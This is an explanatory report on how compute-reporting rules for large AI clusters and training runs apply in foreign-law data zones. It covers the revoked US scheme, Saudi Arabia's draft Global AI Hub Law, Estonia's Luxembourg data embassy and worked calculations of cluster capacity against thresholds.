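# Reporting AI Clusters and Training Runs in Data Zones under Foreign Law

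## What compute reporting is and why foreign-law data zones complicate it

Compute reporting is a form of AI regulation that requires companies to tell a government about very large computing clusters and training runs. The United States began such a scheme in October 2023 and dropped it in January 2025. A foreign-law data zone is a data centre, or a marked-off part of one, where another country's law governs some or all activity by agreement with the host country. Estonia keeps backups of government records in Luxembourg on roughly these terms, and in 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would extend such arrangements to commercial AI and cloud companies. If someone builds a very large cluster in such a zone, it is not obvious which government should receive the report, or whether any government will receive one.

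### Clusters, runs and how to count them

To train an AI model, a developer has computers repeatedly adjust a network's numerical parameters, called weights, until the network's outputs fit a body of data. A training run is one such process. The US Department of Commerce defined the term broadly in the Federal Register (2024) as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". This definition includes the later tuning of a model as well as the long first stage of training.

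The largest runs need many thousands of specialised chips that constantly trade intermediate results, so developers join the chips with very fast networks and operate them as a single machine. That machine is a computing cluster. (Rules differ on how fast the links must be and on whether the chips must all sit in one building.)

Runs and clusters need different units, much as a journey has a length and a car has a speed. The unit for a run is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the figure of interest is the total over the whole run. For a cluster it is operations per second, or OP/s. The US scheme set a run threshold of 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros, and a cluster threshold of 10^20 OP/s, which the law firm Akin, in *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), also gives as 100 exaflops. The two numbers fit together.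 A cluster that sits exactly at the cluster threshold would reach the run threshold in

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days,

if it ran at its theoretical peak, the highest speed that its chips' specifications allow. Real runs fall well short of the peak, so some weeks is a fairer guess. In other words, the cluster threshold picks out machines that could produce a reportable model fairly quickly.

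Governments worry about what a model can do, and the law firm Jenner & Block, in *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, describes a compute threshold as a proxy for those capabilities. Developers who use more computation can train larger models on more data, and such models have generally been more capable. A developer also knows roughly how much computation a training run will take before it begins, when there is no finished model to test.

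It is still a rough proxy. Better training methods produce more capable models from the same number of operations, so a fixed threshold becomes less informative over time. A narrow model can also be dangerous at a much smaller scale. The officials who drafted the US scheme evidently recognized this, because they set a separate threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

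### Reports and licences

A reporting rule requires a company to give information, after which it may carry on without waiting for permission, as it would have to under a licensing rule. The American proposal of 2024 was purely a reporting rule. A company over a threshold would have emailed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that also runs export controls, and BIS would have replied with questions. The text in the Federal Register gave BIS no power to refuse the training run or close the cluster.

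This difference matters for data zones because a gap in a reporting rule can go unnoticed for a long time. An exporter that fails to get a licence for its chips may not lawfully ship them, so the cluster does not get built or gets built with something else. If an operator (the company or public body that runs the data centre or the zone) fails to report, the cluster still works and the government does not know about it.

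### The American scheme, 2023 to 2025

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose two reporting duties (Federal Register, 2023). Under the first, companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, potential "dual-use foundation models" had to give the government continuing information about their training activities, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. A dual-use foundation model was, roughly, a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Under the second duty, any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster had to report the cluster's existence,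 location and total computing power.

Section 4.2(c) of the order also required the Secretary to propose regulations making American cloud providers report any foreign person who used their services to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Providers would have had to collect such reports from their foreign resellers as well. The foreign customer would not have had to report directly to the US government, which would have learned of the run through the American provider.

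The cluster duty drew its legal force from the Defense Production Act, which lets the President demand information from industry to judge whether it can support national defence. BIS used that power on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, to send a one-off mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. A standing rule would instead have required each company to recognise that it was over a threshold and report to BIS.

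BIS proposed that standing rule on 11 September 2024. The reasons it gave in the Federal Register were mostly about defence procurement. The government wanted to know how many US companies had the hardware to build advanced models, whether the models were reliable enough for military products, and how well their owners guarded them. BIS said in its press announcement that the information would also help ensure the technology could withstand cyberattacks and had limited risk of misuse by foreign adversaries.

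The procedure would have been fairly demanding for the few companies it covered. A company over a threshold would have had to notify BIS every quarter and include its plans for the following six months. It would then have had 30 days to answer BIS's questions, 14 days to correct an incomplete filing and seven days to clarify any remaining points. A company that reported and later fell below the thresholds would have had to confirm this every quarter for the next seven quarters. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies were over the thresholds, expected that number to grow, and put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year.

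Section 4.2 of the order had set no nationality limit on who must report a cluster. The BIS proposal also limited this duty to "covered U.S. persons", a term that becomes important when the cluster is abroad.

President Trump revoked President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), and confirmed the revocation in a letter to Congress that March. A second order, Executive Order 14179, required senior officials to identify actions that agencies had taken under the Biden order, and required agencies to suspend, revise or rescind those that conflicted with the new policy (Federal Register, 2025).

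### The federal position in December 2026

The proposed rule never became final. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a public database of AI laws, lists it as proposed and not enacted, though from a copy that dates from November 2024. It is less clear whether the Commerce Department ever formally withdrew the rule. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarised the Department's 2026 regulatory agenda and the one before it, and the rule does not appear in either summary. This is weak evidence, since both summaries cover only rules that affect international trade and an industrial survey might well fall outside them. Formal withdrawal would make little practical difference, because a proposed rule is not binding and the order that called for this one is no longer in force.

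So no general federal duty to report an AI computing cluster is in force. Revoking the order did not affect the Defense Production Act, so a later administration could ask industry the same questions again, as long as Congress keeps the Act in force.

The United States now has a voluntary scheme for testing models before release. President Trump set it up on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Developers may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their ability in cyber operations rather than the number of operations in the training run. The order has no provision on reporting clusters and disclaims any mandatory licensing. The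 Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that coverage has gaps if major developers decline to take part.

Some critics dispute the word "voluntary". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government now in effect licenses frontier models, based largely on two events that same June. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which forced them out of public use. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. These events are decent evidence that developers cannot safely ignore the government, but they concern the release of finished models. Developers still have no general duty to report assembling a cluster of any size, at home or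 abroad.

Export controls come closer to covering the clusters themselves. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by remotely using data centres in third countries. The rule also requires some reporting by exporters that ship chips to certain American-headquartered users in five named countries, but this duty is triggered by a chip transaction rather than by the size of the cluster where the chips end up.

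### Zones under foreign law

Foreign-law data zones grew out of the data embassy, an arrangement in which a state stores copies of its essential records in another country, under legal protection, so that they survive a war or disaster at home. The Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* (2026) traces the practice from Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg to newer plans that would cover live government services and AI computing. Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, on which the Saudi regulator, CST (2025), consulted from 14 April to 14 May 2025, is more commercial. Two of its three kinds of centre are meant for large AI and cloud companies that would serve customers worldwide from Saudi soil. Three states can have an interest in such a zone: the host state, on whose territory it stands; the guest state, whose law applies inside it; and the supplier state, whose export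 controls cover the chips. In practice, the supplier state is the United States.

No general body of law determines which powers the host state gives up to the guest state. As the Tony Blair Institute explains, these arrangements fall outside the Vienna Convention, the treaty that protects ordinary embassies, and each depends on its own agreement between the two states. The existing agreements are mainly about protecting data. The host promises not to interfere, and the guest keeps authority over its own records and systems. The question of compute reporting hardly arises for Estonia, because the servers are its own, but it does arise when a private company has a cluster in the zone.

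American law can govern a data zone in Saudi Arabia without American reporting duties applying there. When a host state lets foreign law govern a zone, that law's limits on who must obey it still apply. For example, if a French statute binds only companies incorporated in France, a Saudi company does not come under it by keeping its servers in a building governed by French law. No one owes the guest state a report unless its rule covers the cluster or the person who holds it.

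The 2024 American proposal defined a "covered U.S. person" as a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, an entity organised under US law (foreign branches included), or an individual located in the United States. Suppose that the United States is the guest state of a zone near Riyadh, and that the zone contains a cluster of 2 × 10^20 OP/s, twice the reporting threshold. A Delaware corporation that acquired the cluster would have to report it whether or not the cluster was in the zone, because the duty follows the company's place of incorporation. A Saudi company that acquired the same cluster would not have to report it under this definition, even though American law governs the zone.

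Even if the zone counted as part of the United States, the Saudi company would remain outside the definition, because location in the United States mattered only for individuals. At most, the people who work in the zone would be covered. A government lawyer would have a little room to argue that the zone does count, because the definition of "United States" names the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five territories but opens with the word "includes".

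The host country's concessions can mean that neither government receives a report. Suppose that Saudi Arabia had its own cluster-reporting rule and agreed not to apply it inside the zone, along with the rest of its technology regulation. The Saudi company would not have to report to the Saudi government, because of the agreement, or to the US government, because of the definition. It would have had to report the same machines to the Saudi government if it had put them in an ordinary Saudi data centre.

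## Establishing which law governs the zone

The Saudi company in that example escapes both governments only because Saudi Arabia agreed not to apply its own rule inside the zone. For a real cluster, someone has to read the documents that created the zone to find out whether the host state made a similar agreement before looking at any threshold.

People often describe a data centre as being "under foreign law" without saying whether the host state has agreed to keep its officials out of the building, to exempt what happens there from its own law, or to give the guest state's law force there. A host can do one of these without the others. At an ordinary embassy, the local police may not enter without permission, but the diplomats inside must still respect local law. The operator of a data zone with only that protection would still be bound by the host's rules, though the host would find it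 hard to enforce them.

### The Saudi draft and its definition of a hub

The draft Global AI Hub Law would give foreign law force on Saudi soil, to a degree that depends on the type of hub. According to *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Al Tamimi & Company, the draft covers private hubs in Articles 3 and 4, extended hubs in Articles 5 and 6, virtual hubs in Articles 7 and 8, termination in Article 9 and the supervising authority in Article 10.

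A hub is a whole data centre in Saudi Arabia, or a part of one that is physically isolated and clearly marked off, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). The definition does not mention size, so a locked cage with a few racks could qualify, as could a campus with hundreds of thousands of chips. Because the boundary is physical, a cluster with chips on both sides of it would be only partly in the hub. This also applies to a virtual hub, which is a physical room or building despite its name.

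O'Connell (2025), in *KSA*, notes that the draft mentions AI only in its title and otherwise refers to "advanced technologies", so it is unlikely to define a training run or a computing cluster. It mainly covers who has authority over hosted data and services, which varies as follows.

| | Private hub | Extended hub | Virtual hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | The guest country's government | An operator, usually a company | A service provider incorporated in Saudi Arabia |
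| Who uses it | The guest country alone | The operator and its subscribers | The provider's customers |
| What creates it | A bilateral agreement | A state-level agreement plus an agreement with the operator | Approval by the Saudi authority |
| What foreign law governs | The whole hub | The operator's services and the data in the hub | Customer content |
| Immunities | Close to those of an embassy | Unclear | None |

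### Private hubs

The guest country's law has its widest reach in a private hub, which Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* describes as operating strictly under that law. But Al Tamimi & Company list duties to keep operations compatible with the draft law itself and with international law, and not to compromise Saudi infrastructure or the Kingdom's digital goals. The duty concerning digital goals is vague enough that the two governments could disagree about it.

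The draft law, as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*, would also give the guest country "appropriate immunities and privileges for the staff, premises, communications, data and technology stack". "Technology stack" presumably includes the chips, in which case Saudi inspectors could not normally enter and count them without the guest's consent. But the bilateral agreement sets the extent of each immunity, so neighbouring private hubs could have quite different protection.

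Saudi officials may still enter in an emergency. O'Connell gives fire and national emergencies as examples, and Singh (2025), in *Saudi Arabia Invites Global Feedback on Draft Global AI Hub Law*, adds floods and cybersecurity threats. If the draft law does include cybersecurity threats, officials could invoke them far more often than fire, because large data centres face them all the time. A guest country would want the bilateral agreement to define which cybersecurity threats allow entry.

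A private hub is for the sole use of the guest country, so that country's government could put a national research supercomputer in one, but a company that sells computing time to the public could not operate there on its own account. It is less clear whether a contractor could train a model there for the guest government, and the bilateral agreement would have to settle that.

### Extended hubs

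A commercial developer with a very large cluster would more likely use an extended hub. The summaries disagree somewhat about what this type is for. O'Connell describes an operator that hosts data for a guest country, and Singh presents it as a solution for governments that cannot run their own infrastructure, but Clyde & Co describe an operator that hosts for itself or for its own subscribers. Clyde & Co's account fits better with the announcement by the Saudi regulator, CST, which named large AI and cloud companies as the target. On that reading, an American developer could build a cluster in an extended hub and train its own models there under American law.

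Each extended hub requires two agreements. Reed Smith describes one between the operator and the Saudi authority and another between the guest country and the authority, while Pinsent Masons calls the state-level document a bilateral agreement with the Kingdom. Reading the state-level agreement is not enough, because the operator's agreement may contain conditions on what the operator installs and what it tells the authority. Outsiders are less likely to see the operator's agreement.

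The reach of foreign law is less certain in an extended hub than in a private one. According to Al Tamimi & Company, the rules for private hubs also apply to extended hubs unless the parties agree otherwise, which would suggest that the guest's law covers the whole site. Clyde & Co say that foreign law governs the operator's services and the data in the hub, and do not mention the hardware. This difference could decide a case about a cluster, because a rule about possessing a large cluster applies to the hardware, whether or not anyone is using it to provide a service. If foreign law covers only services and data, Saudi Arabia has a fair argument that it can still set the rules for the hardware.

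The immunities are uncertain too. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) finds that the draft seems to offer similar privileges to extended hubs, but that its wording is unclear. It would be unwise to assume that a company's cluster has the same protection as a government's until the agreement confirms it.

Al Tamimi & Company reads the draft as keeping the operator subject to Saudi law outside the hub unless Saudi Arabia specifically exempts it. On that reading, a company with one hall in the hub and another across the road cannot extend the hub's status to the second hall just by owning both. The guest country must ensure that its operators comply with the law. This gives its government a reason to ask what they are doing, though the summaries contain no requirement that it ask about computing capacity.

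### Virtual hubs

A virtual hub needs no treaty. Under the draft, a Saudi company runs it, the Saudi authority approves it, and the law of a "designated foreign state" governs customer content. Pinsent Masons explain that this content covers the software, applications, data, text, audio, video and images that a customer or its end users store, transmit or process through the hub. The provider can designate only a country where the customer is domiciled or incorporated.

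Suppose a Saudi provider runs a cluster of 2 × 10^20 OP/s in a virtual hub, and a French company trains a model on it. The training code and data are clearly customer content, and the finished weights very probably are too, since the customer's own work produces them. French law governs all of these. But the chips belong to the provider and are not content, so Saudi law continues to govern the cluster, while French law governs the customer's use of it, or at least the digital material involved.

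To bill the French company, the provider would log how many chips the company used and for how long. Anyone estimating the run's total FLOP would want those logs, but they are probably not customer content, because the customer does not store them or process them through the hub. A French authority with power over the content might still have to ask a Saudi authority for the logs.

Several foreign laws can apply in one virtual hub at once. If a Japanese company rents the other half of the cluster, Japanese law governs that company's content. If the Saudi provider trains a model for itself, there is no customer, so on the draft's logic no foreign law applies. A foreign parent company could have its home law govern the content by setting up a Saudi subsidiary as the provider and becoming its customer, even though the same chips would train the same model.

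Some summaries describe foreign law as reaching further. Clyde & Co, for example, write that the service provider must comply with the designated state's law, which could cover much more than content. The narrower reading seems safer because Pinsent Masons quote the draft's wording on customer content, and Al Tamimi & Company also limit the foreign state's powers to that content.

Within that limit, the foreign state's courts and public authorities have exclusive jurisdiction over the content. They can order a provider to produce, disclose or preserve it, and Saudi authorities would help enforce final orders, as O'Connell explains. But a power to demand particular material differs from a standing duty to report, because an authority that does not know of a training run has no reason to issue an order about it.

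Saudi Arabia would keep a right to act, under its own law or international law, against hosting or processing that its authorities reasonably consider could be "a harmful act against the Kingdom or any other state" or interference in another state's internal affairs. This is a fairly low bar, since no harm needs to have happened, and it lets Saudi Arabia act on behalf of a third country. The right might cover a customer who trains a model to attack foreign power grids. It would not obviously cover one who trains a very large general-purpose model with no harmful aim, which is the typical case that compute reporting was meant to catch.

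### How a hub comes to an end

Under Article 9, the Council of Ministers or its delegate could terminate any hub agreement or cancel any approval to protect the Kingdom's safety, national security and sovereignty, or if Saudi Arabia no longer had diplomatic relations with the guest country. Pinsent Masons report a further clause that rules out any reading of the law that would prejudice Saudi safety, security, diplomatic relations or sovereignty. Together these provisions would let the Kingdom withdraw from nearly any promise in the draft. Closing a hub would hurt Saudi Arabia's reputation, however, and few companies would then build in another.

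The foreign law would continue to apply for a time after termination so that customers could move their data. Law firms disagree about how long. Al Tamimi & Company say that the 120-day period applies to virtual hubs, and that private and extended hubs keep their privileges for whatever period the bilateral agreement sets. Reed Smith similarly describe an agreed period or up to 120 days, depending on the type of hub. Pinsent Masons give 120 days for hub arrangements in general, or longer if the termination notice allows it. The period more likely does depend on the type of hub, because two firms report this and because a state negotiating a treaty would expect to set its own exit terms.

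A cluster exactly at the old American threshold of 10^20 OP/s, running at a third of its theoretical peak, would complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 35 days. An operator could therefore start and finish three such runs during the 120-day transition period, all under the foreign law.

### The register of hubs

The "competent authority" in Article 10 would supervise the scheme. The Council of Ministers would choose it, and CMS mentions as candidates CST and the Saudi Data and AI Authority, which oversees the Kingdom's data protection law. According to O'Connell, the authority would approve each virtual hub and its designated foreign states, monitor compliance with international standards for data security, privacy and lawful conduct, and keep a register of all hubs with their foreign states and agreements.

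Such a register would help with this first step by showing that a site is a hub and which state's law to read. It would not necessarily show how large the site is. None of the law firms' summaries lists chip numbers, electrical supply or OP/s among the things the draft requires anyone to register, and none mentions public access to the register. Singh writes that virtual hub operators would have to keep detailed records and be ready for audits. The law firms do not report this duty, and Singh ties it to compliance with the laws that govern the hosted data.

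This evidence comes from summaries of a short draft, so the draft could still contain a capacity-reporting requirement that every firm thought too minor to mention. The authority could also ask for capacity figures without such a requirement, for instance as a condition of approving a virtual hub. Still, a law meant to track large AI clusters would presumably have made capacity prominent, and law firms writing for data-centre companies would have had good reason to warn them about it.

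### Status in late 2026

The consultation closed in May 2025, and a year later Saudi Arabia had apparently still not enacted the law. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty*, a white paper from May 2026, calls it a draft, and CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* lists it as not enacted. The government may have acted since then, though no announcement is widely known. Anyone assessing a real site should check the Official Gazette, because the law would take effect 60 days after publication there, according to Reed Smith. Even if the government had published it in mid-October 2026, it would not yet be in force in early December.

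So Saudi Arabia probably has no site today that is legally a hub. A foreign company's data centre near Riyadh is an ordinary Saudi data centre unless a separate agreement gives it another status. The final law could also differ from the draft, and how far foreign law applies in extended hubs is an obvious point for the government to clarify.

### Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg

The agreement that Estonia and Luxembourg signed on 20 June 2017 is in force and much easier to interpret, because the bill to approve it in Luxembourg's parliament, the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017), includes the full text. Estonia leases dedicated space in a data centre from Luxembourg and installs its own equipment there. Luxembourg's officials may not enter without approval from Estonia's representative, though approval is presumed in a fire or other dangerous emergency. They may not search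 or seize the equipment or the data, and Estonia may encrypt its communications as it likes.

None of the ten articles applies Estonian law to the premises. Article 8 provides that international and European Union law govern the agreement itself, supplemented by Luxembourg's law where applicable. Luxembourg has given up its usual means of enforcement on the premises, but it has not declared that its law doesn't apply there. That would matter a good deal to a private company running machines there, and someone who knew only the phrase "data embassy" could easily assume that Estonian law had replaced Luxembourg's.

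The agreement is about stored records. Estonia wanted to keep backup copies of important state databases and registers abroad (ERR News, *Estonian government approves setting up data embassy in Luxembourg*), and Euronews (2019) put the amount at terabytes of information on citizens. Article 6 treats everything Estonia stores there as state archives. Article 1's definition of protected equipment covers assets that Estonia owns and uses for storage, and leaves the details for the two states' authorities to agree on. Chips owned by a cloud company would be hard to fit into that definition.

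Article 7 is a further obstacle because it bars Estonia from using the premises in a way that is incompatible with the agreement's purpose, which is to host Estonian data and information systems. The Estonian government could perhaps train a small model on its own registers and argue that it is an information system. If it rented the space to a developer for a training run of 10^26 operations, Luxembourg could reasonably object that this use fell outside the agreement's purpose.

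The Luxembourg agreement and the Saudi draft differ in two other ways that would affect an AI operator. Luxembourg grants no immunities to individuals, whereas the Saudi draft would grant some to a private hub's staff. Either party must give 24 months' notice to end the Luxembourg agreement, compared with 120 days under the Saudi draft. Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021, according to the World Economic Forum.

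### Bahrain's law and G42's digital embassies

A host state can also give foreign law a role through its own legislation, without a separate treaty for each guest. Bahrain did this in 2018 for cloud services to foreign customers. The World Economic Forum describes a system of case-by-case approvals under which Swiss law, for example, can govern data in Bahraini cloud centres. This is close to the Saudi virtual hub and raises the same problem, because foreign law applies to the data while someone else owns the computers. A host can set up such a scheme faster than it can negotiate a treaty, but it can presumably also repeal the statute without anyone else's consent.

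In January 2026, G42, an AI and cloud company in Abu Dhabi, announced what it calls "digital embassies". Since G42's main business is large-scale AI computing, these are presumably meant for running AI systems as well as storing backups. That would make them closer in purpose to a Saudi extended or virtual hub than to Estonia's server room.

The name alone has no legal effect, however. G42 can promise in a contract to keep a foreign government's data separate and to give that government control of the encryption keys, but only the United Arab Emirates can keep its officials out of a building or exempt the building from Emirati law. A government considering the offer should therefore ask to see the treaty or statute behind it. If there is none, the site is subject to Emirati law like other data centres in the country, and the foreign government's protections come only from the contract.

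The World Economic Forum has tried to supply a common framework for all such arrangements in a paper whose contributors include G42's chief strategy officer. It recommends that states agree on immunities, access rights, disclosure, dispute resolution and commercial use, and that operators commission independent audits. The performance figures it wants reported include uptime and how quickly operators resolve incidents, but not installed computing power, even though the paper is about AI infrastructure and treats computing as one of its three building blocks. People who design these zones still seem to think mainly about whether a guest can trust the host with its data, and much less about whether anyone will know how much computing power the zones contain.

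### Questions to put to a zone agreement

Before comparing a cluster or a run with any threshold, it is worth getting answers to the following from the documents themselves.

1. **Is there a binding instrument, and is it in force?** A treaty, a host-state statute, a regulator's approval and a company's contract bind different people. A draft binds nobody. There may also be a separate agreement with the operator.

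2. **Where is the boundary, and who owns the chips inside it?** A site plan and an ownership record will do more here than the zone's name. Check too whether the legal protection depends on ownership, as it seems to in Luxembourg.

3. **What exactly does foreign law govern?** It could be the site, the operator, the operator's services or only the customers' content. If the wording is "content" or "data", assume that the machines remain under the host's law unless another clause moves them.

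4. **Has the host exempted the zone from its law, or only promised not to enter?** An exemption may cover all of the host's law or just a list, such as data protection and telecommunications. A list drawn up in 2025 might well not cover a compute-reporting law that the host passes in 2028.

5. **Which of the guest's laws apply, and as of what date?** Some agreements might import only data protection law. Others might import the guest's law as it stood on the day of signing. The American reporting order lasted less than 15 months, so a zone that froze American law in mid-2024 would have kept an order that Washington itself has since revoked.

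6. **May the zone be used for this at all?** If the agreement permits only government records, a commercial training run is a breach, and its operator can hardly rely on the agreement's protection.

7. **What can the host still see or demand?** Look for emergency entry, equipment lists, approval conditions, registers and any right to act against harmful use.

8. **When does the zone's status end?** A notice period of 120 days or two years may be long enough to complete a run, so the agreement should specify which law governs work that is under way when one side gives notice.

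## Measuring a cluster against a capacity threshold

Once the zone documents show whose law applies to the machines, someone has to work out whether the cluster is large enough to report under that law. In principle, this means multiplying the number of chips by the speed of each. In practice, the two American definitions leave enough unspecified that the same machines can fall above or below the threshold. Neither definition is in force, but a government that wanted a new reporting rule would very likely start from them.

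### The two American definitions

The 2023 order, published in the Federal Register, required the Secretary of Commerce to set the technical conditions and update them regularly. The order's figures applied only until the Secretary set those conditions. The 2024 proposal kept the figure of 10^20 OP/s but changed much of the rest of the definition.

| | 2023 order | 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Location | "physically co-located in a single datacenter" | No condition |
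| Links between machines | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Theoretical maximum for AI training | 10^20 OP/s | More than 10^20 OP/s |
| Sparsity | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| One multiply-accumulate | Not mentioned | Two operations |
| Number precision | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Mayer Brown's note *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development of Advanced* (2024) describes the proposal's threshold as higher than the order's because it requires faster links. The required link speed is higher, but the proposal also dropped the order's single-site condition. Dropping that condition would have brought in more clusters, especially where an operator divides its chips between sites.

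The proposed regulation may not have dropped the condition entirely. It still used the term "data center networking", and an operator could argue that a cable between two cities doesn't qualify. But BIS's summary of the same test, one page earlier in the Federal Register, uses only "networking", so the drafters may not have meant much by adding "data center".

The order also used its cluster definition in the section on cloud providers. Until Commerce set another test, the planned rules would have required a provider to report a foreign customer's training run only if the run exceeded 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster that met the definition. A customer willing to train for longer on a cluster too small to meet the definition would have avoided those reports, however large the run.

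### Which machines form one cluster

Both texts require a cluster's machines to be "transitively connected", but neither explains the phrase. In mathematics, a relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. On the natural reading, two machines belong to the same cluster if a chain of fast enough links joins them, even if no cable runs directly between them.

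Clusters can be identified by crossing out every link at or below the limit on a plan of the network. Each group of machines that is still connected is one cluster, and its capacity is the sum of its machines' capacities.

Suppose a data centre has three halls, each with 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A 400 Gbit/s link joins the first hall to the second, and a 200 Gbit/s link joins the second to the third. Under the order, all 60,000 chips form one cluster, since both links exceed 100 Gbit/s. Under the proposal, the slower link does not count, so the chips form two clusters, one of 40,000 and one of 20,000. If sparsity is left out, neither cluster reaches 10^20 OP/s on any reading of the threshold, but the 60,000 chips together can.

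The example also exposes a weakness in the wording, because on a literal reading a single 400 Gbit/s link makes two halls of 20,000 chips one cluster, even though it is far too slow for them to train a model together in the ordinary way. Ten parallel links of 200 Gbit/s would carry five times as much data but might not count as joining the halls. The proposal doesn't specify whether the limit applies to each link or to the total between two machines, so an official would have to decide.

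The proposed limit would exempt little new equipment from the rule. NVIDIA lists networking of 0.45 terabytes per second for each of its 2026 Rubin chips, counting both directions. That is 1,800 Gbit/s each way, six times the limit. To avoid the rule, an operator would have to choose unusually slow links, which would slow training.

The order's single-data-centre condition is also vague, because large sites are often campuses with several buildings. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of AI data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements, treats nearby buildings with a common hardware owner or operator as one data centre. It has no hard limit on distance but uses ten kilometres as a rule of thumb. It also warns that the buildings may not share a network. A regulator could reasonably use a narrower definition, counting only a single building or the buildings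 within a single fence.

Clusters also grow, so the date of measurement matters. The proposal would have required quarterly notices to include plans for the next six months. According to Epoch AI, CoreWeave's site in Denton, Texas, had the capacity of about 40,000 H100s at the end of 2025 and about 130,000 by 23 February 2026. If the rule had been in force and CoreWeave had already planned that expansion, its notice of 15 October 2025 should have mentioned the cluster, which was then still well under the threshold.

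### What counts as an operation

The capacity in both definitions is the theoretical peak, so the share of it that a real training run achieves (its utilisation) does not matter. A cluster that sits idle all year has the same capacity as one that never stops. For a cluster with several types of chip,

capacity = (number of type 1 × peak speed of type 1) + (number of type 2 × peak speed of type 2) + …

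The peak speeds come from the manufacturer's data sheets, which give several figures for each chip. Most mistakes come from choosing the wrong one.

Training a neural network consists largely of multiply-accumulate steps, which multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. A chip can do both in one step, written D = A × B + C. The proposal would have counted this as two operations, which it described as the industry's convention. Chip makers already follow that convention in their data sheets, so the published figure does not need to be doubled. An operator who counted each step once would report half the true capacity.

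**Number precision.** Chips can store a number in 64, 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits. Using fewer bits makes each number less exact but lets the chip do more operations per second. On the H100, moving from 16 bits to 8 doubles the peak speed. The peak speeds at different precisions are alternatives, so adding them together would be wrong.

**Sparsity.** A chip can skip multiplications by zero if enough of a model's weights are zero in a pattern the chip supports. Manufacturers often publish a peak speed that counts the skipped multiplications. A calculation without this shortcut is called dense. An asterisk marks the sparse figures in NVIDIA's H100 data sheet, and according to a footnote in one version (NVIDIA, 2024), speeds are half as high without sparsity. The proposal specifies "without sparsity", so the lower number applies. The order has no such words, so an official could have argued that "theoretical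 maximum" meant the highest number on the sheet.

Neither definition specifies a numerical precision, which is a more serious gap. Both refer to capacity for training AI, so the sensible figure is the highest dense speed at a precision that developers use for training. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses 8-bit precision, on the grounds that most frontier training runs now use 8-bit floating-point numbers without sparsity. Its older rule, in the *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025), took the highest dense figure among the 32-, 16- and 8-bit formats, which gives the same answer for an H100.

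An operator that trained only at 16 bits could have objected, and in 2023 the objection would have been fair because 16-bit training was then more common. The objection is weak today. A theoretical maximum measures what the machines could do, regardless of how one operator uses them.

### A worked example with 60,000 H100 chips

A cluster of 60,000 H100 chips in one building, with 400 Gbit/s links throughout, passes the location and link tests in both texts. Whether it meets the capacity threshold therefore depends on the speed per chip.

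| Figure from the data sheet | One chip, OP/s | 60,000 chips, OP/s | Chips needed for 10^20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, sparse | 3.96 × 10^15 | 2.37 × 10^20 | about 25,300 |
| 8-bit, dense | 1.98 × 10^15 | 1.19 × 10^20 | about 50,500 |
| 16-bit, dense | 9.9 × 10^14 | 5.9 × 10^19 | about 101,100 |

The cluster is 19 per cent over the threshold at dense 8-bit precision and 41 per cent under it at dense 16-bit precision, although the chips and the models that anyone could train on them are the same. On the reading above, the 8-bit result is the right one, so the operator should report the cluster.

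The name "H100" also covers versions with different peak speeds. These figures are for the SXM version, which plugs into a special server board. The PCIe version, a card for ordinary servers, has an 8-bit peak of 3.026 × 10^15 OP/s sparse, or 1.513 × 10^15 dense. The dense total for 60,000 of those cards is 9.1 × 10^19 OP/s, which is under the threshold even at 8 bits.

The edition of the data sheet can also matter when a cluster is close to the threshold. The version with the footnote rounds the SXM chip's sparse speed up to 4 × 10^15 OP/s. A cluster of 50,200 chips would have a capacity just over 10^20 OP/s if calculated from that figure, and just under it if calculated from the more exact one. Few operators will fall in so narrow a gap, but one that does should keep a copy of the data sheet it used.

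### The same calculation for a 2026 chip

NVIDIA's data sheet for the Rubin chip already gives training speeds as dense figures, so they don't need to be halved as the H100's do. Only the 4-bit figure for inference (running a finished model), 5 × 10^16 OP/s, is sparse. Halving it would understate the chip's dense 4-bit training speed, which is 3.5 × 10^16 OP/s.

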